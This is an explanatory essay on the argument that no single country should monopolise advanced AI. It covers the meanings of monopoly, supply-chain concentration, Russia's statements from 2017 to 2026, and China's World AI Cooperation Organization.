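# The argument that no single country should monopolise advanced AI, and its history in international relations

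## What it would mean for one country to monopolise advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of it. Most other countries rent it over the internet or download the versions that developers give away. Russia, China and many other states hold that no single country should control this technology. The opposing view, influential in Washington, is that one country or one alliance should stay ahead.

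On 18 July 2026, Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the Russian presidential administration, said that no country can determine the future of AI alone and that the technology is "too important to become anyone's monopoly", according to RIA Novosti's *ИИ не может стать чьей-то монополией, заявил Орешкин*. He was in Shanghai for the high-level meeting of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. Nine days earlier, at a UN meeting on AI governance, the Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov said that AI should not serve only "a narrow circle of privileged states and corporations", in the wording of Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). Several speakers at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi also wanted cooperation to stop AI from concentrating power and wealth in a few nations, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders'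 Plenary* (2026).

These officials are objecting to several different things, and the word "monopoly" covers at least four of them.

### Four meanings of monopoly

In the plainest sense, a state monopolises advanced AI when it alone has frontier models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle very powerful AI, considers an extreme version in which AI leads to a "superweapon" and gives its owner a "strategic monopoly". Writers on the subject also use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. No state is the sole owner of frontier models now. In a sample of 164 released in 2025, Akimitsu (2026) found that 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones (*Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint on the AI supply chain). This count is weak evidence of which models were best, but it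 rules out sole possession.

A state can also be the only source of something that everyone else needs. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu explains why this control matters even though gallium costs a chipmaker very little. If an input makes up a thousandth of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only about a tenth of one per cent. The danger is that the supply stops, because chips that need gallium can't be made without it at any price. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Its control of gallium gave China a way to obstruct other countries' AI models, though it did not improve China's own.

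Power over access is a separate kind of power, which the US government used in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff. The letter arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, point out that the United States had applied export controls to chips but never before to an AI model. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

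Vladimir Putin described this fear in November 2026, when he said Russia must avoid a situation in which "someone presses a button and everything stops working". Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) reports that he had in mind foreign partners who had already withdrawn from Russian enterprises. The June order still fell short of a monopoly over access, which would require that customers have no comparable alternative. Washington controlled two products, but Anthropic had competitors, and the company maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws that had apparently alarmed the government.

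Finally, one state might write the rules for everyone. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a regulation that sorted the world's countries into three tiers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), eighteen close allies got preferential access to American AI technology, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration rescinded the regulation that May, before its main obligations took effect. The countries in the middle tier had no vote on either decision. The rule had force abroad because those countries wanted American-controlled chips, so the power to write rules depended on control of an input. Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا* (2026) reports that Alimov objected to both kinds of power in July 2026, when he criticised governments that impose their own standards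 and use sanctions to deny developing countries the tools to build models.

The right remedy depends on which complaint a government is making. A seat at the UN addresses a complaint about the rules, but it doesn't help a hospital whose software has stopped working. The hospital could use a downloadable model, though that wouldn't change the rules.

### What a state could control

A state might try to control at least five parts of frontier AI: chips, data centres, model weights, skilled people and deployment. *Sovereign AI* (2025) instead lists data, compute, models and norms, while *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) adds electricity and water. On any of these lists, a country can be strong in one part and weak in another.

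Chips are the hardest part to reproduce, and no country makes them alone. Akimitsu measures each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of every participant's market share, multiplied by 10,000, so a single supplier scores 10,000 and two equal suppliers score 5,000. American authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

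| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models, by firm | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

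Some of these shares come from commercial market trackers and change from quarter to quarter, but small changes don't affect the overall pattern. Many companies sell AI, but the machines and materials they rely on each come from only one or two places, in different countries. An American chip designer needs a Dutch machine, a Taiwanese factory, memory that is mostly Korean and a Chinese metal.

Analysts disagree about how long such positions last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the chip supply chain as narrow, easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, but notes that China is developing its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing a fast-growing grey market and developers who adapt their algorithms to use less computing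 power. Both can be right, since smuggling chips is much easier than building a factory to make them.

AI chips run in data centres, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A shortage of electricity can therefore hold back a country that has plenty of chips. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu. Hosting a data centre also does not guarantee control over it. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

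Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them and, with enough compute, run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports that Russian firms run the Chinese open-weight models Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers. These firms can therefore use models that they did not build and that nobody can switch off from abroad. However, the same report describes a critical shortage of computing power in Russia. The developer of an open-weight model, or the developer's government, may also withhold the next version.

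People are probably the part of an AI monopoly that a state controls least, because they can leave and take their knowledge with them. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that "money alone does not buy" the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories. They also cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. They compare AI to encryption, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

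The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, published the view that deploying AI models in factories, ministries and armies matters more than having the best model or the most complete rules. Brookings finds a similar emphasis in China, where policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics than about a single race to the most capable system. Putin, who said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, now says that owning the latest generation "no longer guarantees technological superiority". Countries that trail at the frontier have an obvious reason to prefer this view, but a model gives its owner little power until it is put to use, and a country that uses a slightly worse model widely may gain more from it.

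### Companies, duopolies and alliances

Private companies built the American models, so it is unclear whether a monopoly would belong to the state. Anthropic, for example, has clashed with the US government over its models. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In June Anthropic publicly called the export order unjustified but complied the same day. When access returned, it promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it settled that government, not the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. Beijing has had its own controls on model releases since 2023, according to Compliance Week (2026).

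A company can own a model while its government decides who abroad may use it, so a market with many sellers can look like a monopoly to users in other countries. In Akimitsu's figures, the concentration index for frontier-model production stays near 500 when measured by developer, which indicates many competing producers. The index measured by the developers' country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released through July.

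A score a little above 5,000 indicates a duopoly. The United States and China also hold about nine-tenths of the world's frontier computing power between them. For a third country, two suppliers are better than one, though it still doesn't control its own access to AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries afraid of an American cut-off may turn to Chinese systems. Woodward and Rogoyski are more wary of that option, because China could restrict its own firms' future models too.

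Alliances make it even harder to say what counts as one country's monopoly. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reported that Putin warned in 2023 of a monopoly held by "the West", a group of states. *Digital economy* (2026), from the AI Centre at MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, describes Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on chip and AI supply chains, as an American attempt to secure a monopoly. Some Western writers want allies to pool their AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led allied project that might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and presents this as more legitimate than a single national or corporate effort.

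Whether that would be joint control depends on whether the junior partners could say no. The June 2026 order is not encouraging, since at first it made no exception for allies, and the French president complained that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. The Netherlands, however, has bargaining power that allies who only buy lack, because its company ASML supplies irreplaceable chipmaking equipment.

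### Four ideas from international relations

Sovereign equality is the principle in the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing whatever their size, so Nauru's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as China's. Alimov appealed to this principle in July 2026 when he argued that discussion of AI belongs in the UN rather than in closed formats. It supports a state's claim to a say in the rules, but it is much less obvious that it supports a claim to chips or models.

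The balance of power is the condition in which no state is strong enough to dominate the others, or the policy of seeking that condition. Britain pursued this policy by joining successive coalitions against Napoleon's France.

Hegemony is the position of a state so much stronger than the rest that it can set the terms on which they deal with one another. The United States did this in 1944 when it put the dollar at the centre of the world's monetary system. Weaker states may accept a hegemon and even benefit from it, which is one reason allies and rivals can view the same American lead in AI so differently.

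In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel threatened, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up less safe. The race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914 is an example. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to AI. If the United States alone had AI that outperformed people at most mental work, foreign governments might fear for their survival and might be willing to risk nuclear war to prevent that monopoly.

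These ideas can lead to different conclusions. Two evenly matched AI powers would satisfy someone who cares about the balance of power, but the other 190 or so states would be as dependent as before, so the argument from sovereign equality would be just as strong.

### The main positions and the disputed questions

Opponents of a monopoly, including Russia and China, say that no country should be the only one to have frontier AI, decide who may use it or write its rules. They want these decisions made in bodies where every state has a seat, and most also want domestic models.

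Some argue that the United States, alone or with its allies, should stay ahead in AI. The American government's stated aim, which Tech Policy Press quotes, is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which the winner uses a decisive strategic advantage to stop every other country's AI programme.

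*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both a monopoly on advanced AI and unrestricted chip sales. Under its "Multipolar Strategy", rival powers would deter one another from seizing control and keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states.

Another group wants the leading powers to restrain the technology together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says Washington can choose between a US-led project and a control regime that includes China, and calls the race self-defeating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that at most one party could win, and it might not be the United States.

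Underneath these positions are four disagreements about how the world works, and history and measurement can say something about each:

1. Can a lead in AI last long enough to become a monopoly?
2. Is rough parity between rivals safer than the dominance of one power?
3. Can states share a dangerous technology under inspection without also spreading the weapons it makes possible?
4. Do states shut out of a technology ever win access to it, and if so, how?

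## Russia's argument against an AI monopoly, 2017 to 2026

Russian officials have objected to an AI monopoly since at least 2017, and they have meant three different things by it. Sometimes they claim that no state should use AI to dominate others. Sometimes they complain that sanctions and export bans keep some countries from getting the technology at all. More and more often, they claim that each state should control the models its own citizens and ministries use. A government could hold any one of these views and reject the other two. Russian officials tend to combine them in speeches, and the balance among them has changed a good deal over the nine years.

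### Putin's speeches, 2017 to 2025

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world. He also called it "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", as Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, but some outlets reported his remarks as a plan for Russian conquest. In the translation GantNews carried, he did not want a monopoly in any particular "pair of hands". Both versions of the monopoly remark come from the press. The official text of his opening remarks, the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), does not mention AI, but in it he told the pupils that some countries had better technology and that Russia needed a leap forward to keep its sovereignty.

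Putin also promised that if Russia became the leader in AI, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it does with nuclear technology. That comparison makes the promise much narrower, because Russia builds reactors for other countries and sells them fuel on terms it sets, but doesn't give them weapons designs. Even if Russia had shared its AI, it would still have held the position that Putin called undesirable, and other countries would have had only his word that the sharing would continue.

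Putin approved a national AI strategy running to 2030 in the Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019). When he returned to the subject of monopoly on 24 November 2023, Russia was at war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI* noted that the war had driven many scientists out of the country and brought sanctions that hindered high-tech imports.

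Putin was talking about the Russian market, although the Reuters headline makes his complaint sound global. "Monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable," he said, according to TASS's *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous'*. AP's *Putin to boost AI work in Russia to fight a Western monopoly* (2023) has nearly the same wording. The harm he had in mind was largely cultural. In the retelling in Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), an algorithm that learns only from English-language data may treat Russian science, music and literature as if they did not exist. Most of the speech was about what Russians would find on their screens, but he also said that the technological world of the future must be "multipolar", meaning that it should have several centres of power.

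Putin's remedy for an AI monopoly was sovereign AI, which a state can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. In November 2024 he told the Valdai Club, a yearly foreign-policy forum, that Russia must develop its own. The education ministry added his remarks to a patriotic lesson for older pupils, the first time it had changed the course mid-semester because of a presidential speech, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024).

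His speech that December at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-owned bank Sber, is the fullest early statement and also the most mixed. In the transcript, the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), Putin argues that the people who design AI build their values, language and history into it, so a country that wants "worldview sovereignty" has to make its own. He offers countries of the Global South technical help and joint projects "based on equal access to knowledge", and help with models in languages other than Russian. He also says that Russia must become a world leader in creating and using AI. These aims are not strictly incompatible, but it is odd for an opponent of dominance to hold both.

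By November 2025 the emphasis was almost entirely on control. Putin said that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems" and needed a full range of its own models, with Russian specialists supervising every stage of training and testing (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). He wanted Russia to rely solely on its own technology in government, security and policing (TASS, *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions*, 2025). He also wanted a new body to coordinate the work on domestic models (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

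### The diplomatic statements of 2026

Russian diplomats emphasise domination and access more when they address foreign audiences. On 8 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov called it alarming that two states hold 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity while developing countries host under 2 per cent of its data centres. He said it was extremely hard to speak of equal cooperation under such conditions. RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026) identifies the two states as the United States and China. The news site News.ru has the full quotation, and RBC, a Russian business outlet, traces the numbers to a report UN experts presented at the meeting.

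The next day he told Sputnik that AI must not become "a tool for imposing foreign solutions". He wanted the UN to guarantee sovereign equality and non-interference in states' internal affairs, though the second has more to do with control at home than with sharing AI. Nine days later in Shanghai, Maxim Oreshkin of the presidential administration said that AI was too promising for "political dividing lines" to limit it, and offered cooperation based on mutual benefit and respect for national interests, according to RIA Novosti.

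In an interview that Vesti, the state television news service, summarised on 28 August, foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said that Washington was splitting countries into AI blocs. He described Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping, as a way to gather as many countries as possible under an American umbrella, write the rules for commercial and military uses of AI, and keep members from crossing over to China. He called Russia a founder of the Chinese-initiated WAICO, which he said was open to all. Seven weeks earlier, Alimov had called the concentration of power in two countries alarming. Lavrov treated only the United States as the problem while praising China for its discipline and speed.

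Alimov's statement of 12 October makes all three claims. Donald Trump had begun to say "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence", and Alimov objected to the new term. According to the business news agency Prime, he saw it as a retreat from the principle that people should keep control of significant decisions, and as another sign of an American drive for technological dominance. He said Russia wants non-discriminatory access to technology and resources, resistance to one-sided restrictions and to "technological colonialism", and developers who obey the laws of each country where they operate. Putin had earlier used the phrase "technological colonialism" about nuclear power. In World Nuclear News' *New nuclear financing models need to be developed, says Putin*, he tells a Moscow conference that Russia does not make its partners dependent on Russian technical solutions.

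Russia continued to offer to share AI through the year. In March, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told a forum in Kazakhstan that Russia would share AI with its partners, and he recommended Russian products, saying they take account of users' language and culture (Business Magazine, *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin*, 2026). On 28 October, at the Russia–Africa summit in Moscow, foreign ministry official Andrei Akulchev said that Russia would share its potential in AI "honestly, as equals, without political conditions" (RIA Novosti, in Russian).

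Putin made the last of these statements at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. He repeated his fear that someone abroad might press a button and stop Russian systems, and added that a supplier might secretly use its software for its own purposes. According to TASS, he predicted that as AI spreads into every part of life, it will become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize".

### Sovereign models and open access

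Russia's demand for control at home is in tension with its demand for access abroad. It asks other governments to lift restrictions on technology exports while discouraging its own institutions from adopting foreign technology. The two demands are compatible if Russia wants foreign chips but not foreign chatbots. On that reading, "non-discriminatory access" means that governments can get the means of building AI, not that Russian citizens can freely use whichever model is best.

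Putin's argument about values is more of a problem, because it also applies to Russian exports. If a foreign model quietly passes its builders' values on to its users, then a Russian model in a Kenyan ministry passes Russian values on to Kenyans. The offer of help with models in other languages is only a partial answer, because language is just one part of what Putin says builders put into a model. A country that took his warning seriously would have to be as wary of Russian models as of Californian ones.

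Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes Putin as saying that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive and need giant computing centres. If he is right, few states can follow his advice to build their own, and most would have weak models or none if every country relied on sovereign AI. Those states would have less money for open access if they spent more on domestic control.

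Foreign open-weight models satisfy the demand for access and a good part of the demand for control, since nobody abroad can switch them off, and Alimov's October list gives special attention to open-source ones. They do not meet Putin's test of values, because foreigners trained them. In November he made the test stricter. According to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, he cited research on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes its traits to another, similar model through the data it generates. By that standard, even a Russian model that learned from the outputs of a foreign one would be suspect. Yet the Kremlin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov has said, according to the news service NSN, that Yandex, one of Russia's two main developers, did not build its platform from scratch and took the "first little stone" from abroad. Russian firms also run the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

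Controlling its own AI doesn't protect a country from domination either. The country could own a modest model that nobody can switch off and still face a rival whose AI is far better at finding weaknesses in the country's power grid. Sovereign AI protects a country from its supplier, but how much it helps against an enemy depends on how good the model is.

### The argument in steps

Two arguments can be assembled from these statements. One concerns domination:

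1. A state with a large enough lead in AI can dominate other states.
2. States are equals in law, and none has a right to dominate another.
3. Other states can't rely on the leader to restrain itself.
4. So no state should have a national monopoly on frontier AI.

The other concerns dependence:

1. Governments and economies will soon be unable to work without AI.
2. Whoever supplies a country's AI can withdraw it, use it covertly or influence what its users believe.
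3. No country can rely on a foreign supplier's goodwill.
4. So a state needs either access that nobody can withdraw or models of its own.

The argument about domination depends mostly on its third step. Without that step, a monopoly might be harmless, because a well-behaved leader could share everything and threaten nobody. Putin's 2017 promise assumed that Russia would be such a leader. The second step is the least controversial of the four, but it proves less than it seems to. Legal equality forbids one state to coerce another, but it has never required states to be equally strong.

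The argument about dependence is better supported, because foreign partners did leave Russian enterprises. In the November 2026 remarks that the agency Interfax published, Putin did not mention that they left because of a war he had started. Even a country that disapproves entirely of Russia's conduct can learn from this that foreign suppliers sometimes leave when they are most needed.

The claim about beliefs is the weak part. Subliminal learning is an effect of models on other models, so it doesn't show that a chatbot changes its user's convictions. That may well happen, but it needs separate evidence.

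The last step of that argument lets a state either gain access to foreign technology or build its own, and this choice explains much of Russia's behaviour. Access is cheaper, and a state that trusted its suppliers would choose it. Russia doesn't trust them, so it pays for domestic models. But those models need chips and other inputs that sanctions deny it, so it also keeps asking for access.

### What Putin's revision changes

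In November 2026 Putin took back his claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, saying that the situation had changed radically. In Interfax's version of his remarks, he said that having even the newest generation of AI "by itself" no longer guarantees technological superiority or lasting development. He said that to lead, a country must also reorganise its management, production and social services so that people and autonomous systems work well together.

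This weakens the first step of the argument about domination. If owning the best model does not bring supremacy, a country that alone owned it would be less dangerous, and preventing a monopoly would be less urgent. It is also hard to see why diplomats should spend years trying to prevent a monopoly if AI is becoming "impossible to monopolize".

That step can still be defended, however. Putin said that possession no longer *guarantees* superiority, but it could still make superiority much more likely. Even on his revised view, other states would have every reason to worry about a state that had the best models and used them well. His remark about monopoly was also a prediction, and it depended on AI first spreading through the whole economy. He remained concerned about the military side. In the same speech, he warned that AI agents could become a stronger instrument for causing harm and spoke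 of a "black October" of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Putin's revised position doesn't weaken the argument about dependence, and arguably strengthens it. A hospital or factory that has rebuilt its work around AI suffers more from a cut-off than one that is only experimenting with it, and Putin wants Russia to rebuild everything around AI. The harm to the hospital doesn't depend on whether its model was the best in the world. His revised position therefore gives Russia a strong reason to want a secure supply of AI, but only a moderate reason to fear a single leader. The foreign ministry's complaints about American dominance fit Putin's 2017 view better than his current one.

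He told the conference that the commercial success of the huge investments in AI was "most likely not guaranteed" and warned banks lending to such projects to be careful. Russian foundation models, with a smaller market, would presumably find it even harder to make a profit. According to RIA Novosti's Crimean service, he plans to create conditions for their rapid adoption everywhere, with companies and government bodies feeding their experience back to domestic developers. Russian institutions would then bear part of the burden, by paying more or using worse software.

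### The charge of self-interest

Critics say Russia opposes an AI monopoly because it is losing the race and wants the winners to share. They are right that Russia is behind, and Russian officials largely confirm it.

Peskov told the Territory of Meanings forum that Russia lags behind the two leaders, the United States and China. He placed Russia among five countries still in the race and said that Sber's GigaChat and the Yandex models were of a very high standard but "cannot compete" with the leading American language models. He hoped that "inhuman efforts" would reduce the gap. Akulchev claimed in October that Russia is in the world's top ten for total computing power, with AI adoption above 30 per cent in priority sectors. A place in the top ten is modest for a country that offers to supply Africa, because the top two hold so much of the world's capacity. Putin has admitted that some other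 countries invest far more, though he considers Russia's specialists fully competitive.

*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, rates the country lower still. Kiselev writes that war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened the gap, and that GigaChat is a niche product that serves the domestic market, mainly the state. VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, has lost more than 80 per cent of its share value in five years despite state support and little competition. Successful companies have moved abroad. Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands, signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have got that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because foreign clients don't want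 Russian agencies reading their data.

Kiselev's deeper explanation is about institutions. He cites the historian of science Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016 that they wanted "the milk without the cow": new technology without the secure property, independent courts and political competition that let inventors profit from it. Research spending as a share of the Russian economy has barely changed since 2010. If Kiselev is right, ending sanctions would help Russia much less than its diplomats imply. Share prices and research budgets fit his account, but they can't be used to separate the effect of weak courts from that of war. China has also reached the frontier even though one party controls its state and courts.

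Russia has an especially direct interest in the claim about access, since Western sanctions block its purchases of advanced chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russia adapts smuggled components for AI-assisted weapons. A Western government will suspect that some of the chips it let through in the name of equal access would end up in drones over Ukraine. Putin's domestic programme does not ease that suspicion, since the key topic of an April 2026 Kremlin meeting on sovereign models was the link between AI and national defence, according to *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). It was published by www1.ru, a minor outlet that cites the Kremlin press service.

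The sovereign-model law that Putin signed in July 2026 created two official ranks for large foundation models, "sovereign" and "national". To obtain either, a developer has to confirm that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values", and accredited laboratories may check this with the digital ministry's approval. The values requirement gives the Russian state influence over what the models tell Russians, but it doesn't affect whether a foreign government can switch a model off. "Sovereignty" here therefore covers both independence from foreign suppliers and supervision of citizens, and a person could support one while opposing the other.

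Russia's votes at the UN are harder to reconcile with its speeches. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to adopt resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted no. Russia voted no again in December 2024, when a follow-up passed by 166 votes to 3. Later that month the Assembly passed resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. The three resolutions mostly asked for reports and consultations, and none would have banned a weapon.

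Russia's stated reason for voting against was that talks on autonomous weapons belong in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that a second track would split the work. The Geneva group decides by consensus, so Russia can block any outcome there. Russia had lost heavily in the Assembly, where each state has one vote. A Russian diplomat could reply that consensus respects sovereign equality better than voting does, because no majority can override a state. That argument is coherent, but dozens of UN members don't belong to the convention, and Alimov's praise for a forum in which every state gets a hearing fits the Assembly much better than the Geneva group. In November 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons.

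### What a motive can show

None of this refutes the argument, which may be right even though Russia has an obvious interest in making it. Whether a supplier can cut a country off, or whether a dominant state would restrain itself, doesn't depend on who raises the matter. Governments with quite different interests have also raised it. The president of France, an American ally, complained about European dependence after the American order of June 2026.

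The simple version of the charge also fits the dates badly. Putin warned against a monopoly in 2017, before the sanctions of 2022 and before ChatGPT, so neither can have caused the objection. He gave the warning in the same talk in which he imagined Russia winning, though he may already have been hedging, since he told the same pupils that other countries had better technology.

Russia's motives matter when judging its promises. Anyone can assess the claim that "no state should dominate" without trusting Putin, but "we will share without political conditions" is a forecast of Russia's own behaviour, and the main evidence for judging it is Russia's record and incentives. The 2017 promise required nothing of Russia, because it applied only if Russia led in AI, which it doesn't.

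Russia would show that its argument is sincere by acting on it even when that requires a sacrifice. Sber's release of the weights of some GigaChat models is a little evidence of sincerity, because Moscow can't take them back from foreign users, but releasing models that trail the leaders is a smaller sacrifice than releasing the best one. Contracts would be better evidence than speeches. An African government that adopts Russian AI could ask for the right to inspect the model, retrain it on local values and switch to another supplier, and then see whether the service continues after it votes against Russia over Ukraine.

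Russia could also apply its principle to friendly countries. As a founding member of WAICO with a voice there, it could press China over Chinese chips and future Chinese models in the same terms it uses about American ones. Alimov's remark about the 90 per cent moved slightly in that direction, but Lavrov's interview moved away from it.

Putin has proposed that every mobile operating system in Russia show users a screen for choosing their AI model or agent, because phones now often come with a single foreign one. That would reduce a real concentration of power, as long as the foreign models stay on the list.

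## How China, developing countries and middle powers make the argument

Russia objects to an AI monopoly as a country that has fallen behind. China is one of the two leaders, so it can offer other countries models and training, but those countries might also object to its lead. Developing countries argue from fairness, since they have few data centres and little say in the rules. Middle powers such as Canada and France can afford good AI, but they fear that foreign suppliers will one day stop selling it to them.

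### From China's 2023 initiative to WAICO

Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the initiative, China argues that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It concludes that governments should not form exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, or use a technological monopoly to disrupt the supply chain. It also wants developing countries to have a bigger voice, and supports talks within the UN on an international AI body.

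The best argument for this position is that an exception for national security can grow until it covers the whole technology. Almost any advanced use of AI has some military relevance, and the government imposing the restriction is the only judge of how much. A chip that trains a weapons system can also train a model that reads X-rays, so a government that blocks the chip to stop the weapon also blocks the medical use. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi opposed stretching national security in this way and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). But the military danger may be real, and the exporter usually can't check what a chip is doing once it has left. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a single judge, but not a reason to have no controls.

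On 26 July 2025, China proposed an organisation to put these ideas into practice. CGTN's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) described it as a platform for matching supply with demand, which means connecting countries that need AI with those that can provide it. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced membership before 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement.

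The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

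China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains in an article-by-article review that the agreement covers only civilian AI. Its purposes include making AI available to all, narrowing the gap in access and dealing with risks. WAICO is to match supply with demand among its members, help them train people, align their rules and technical standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. None of these functions obliges members to provide chips or models. The most concrete duty he describes is an annual budget contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Companies, individuals and other governments may also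 contribute money if the members approve.

A Council of all the members makes decisions. It must first seek consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The quorum is two-thirds of the membership. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but under the rule he describes the minimum is 14 if everyone present votes, because the quorum is 20 and two-thirds of 20 is just over 13. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and the minimum is 18. He mentions no veto for China or anyone else.

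He is more worried that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. A Council of three could meet with two members present, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. China's legislature was the first to ratify, on 6 November 2026. The Russian accounting site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but the Russian government's decree accepting it came into force that same day, so the site may have confused the two.

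China's offers so far are modest. Xi announced 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries and cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League and the African Union. Divided among some 130 developing countries, that is fewer than 40 places each, which would help a ministry use AI but not build a frontier model. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), also lists regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. She thinks WAICO mostly repackages things China was already doing with individual countries.

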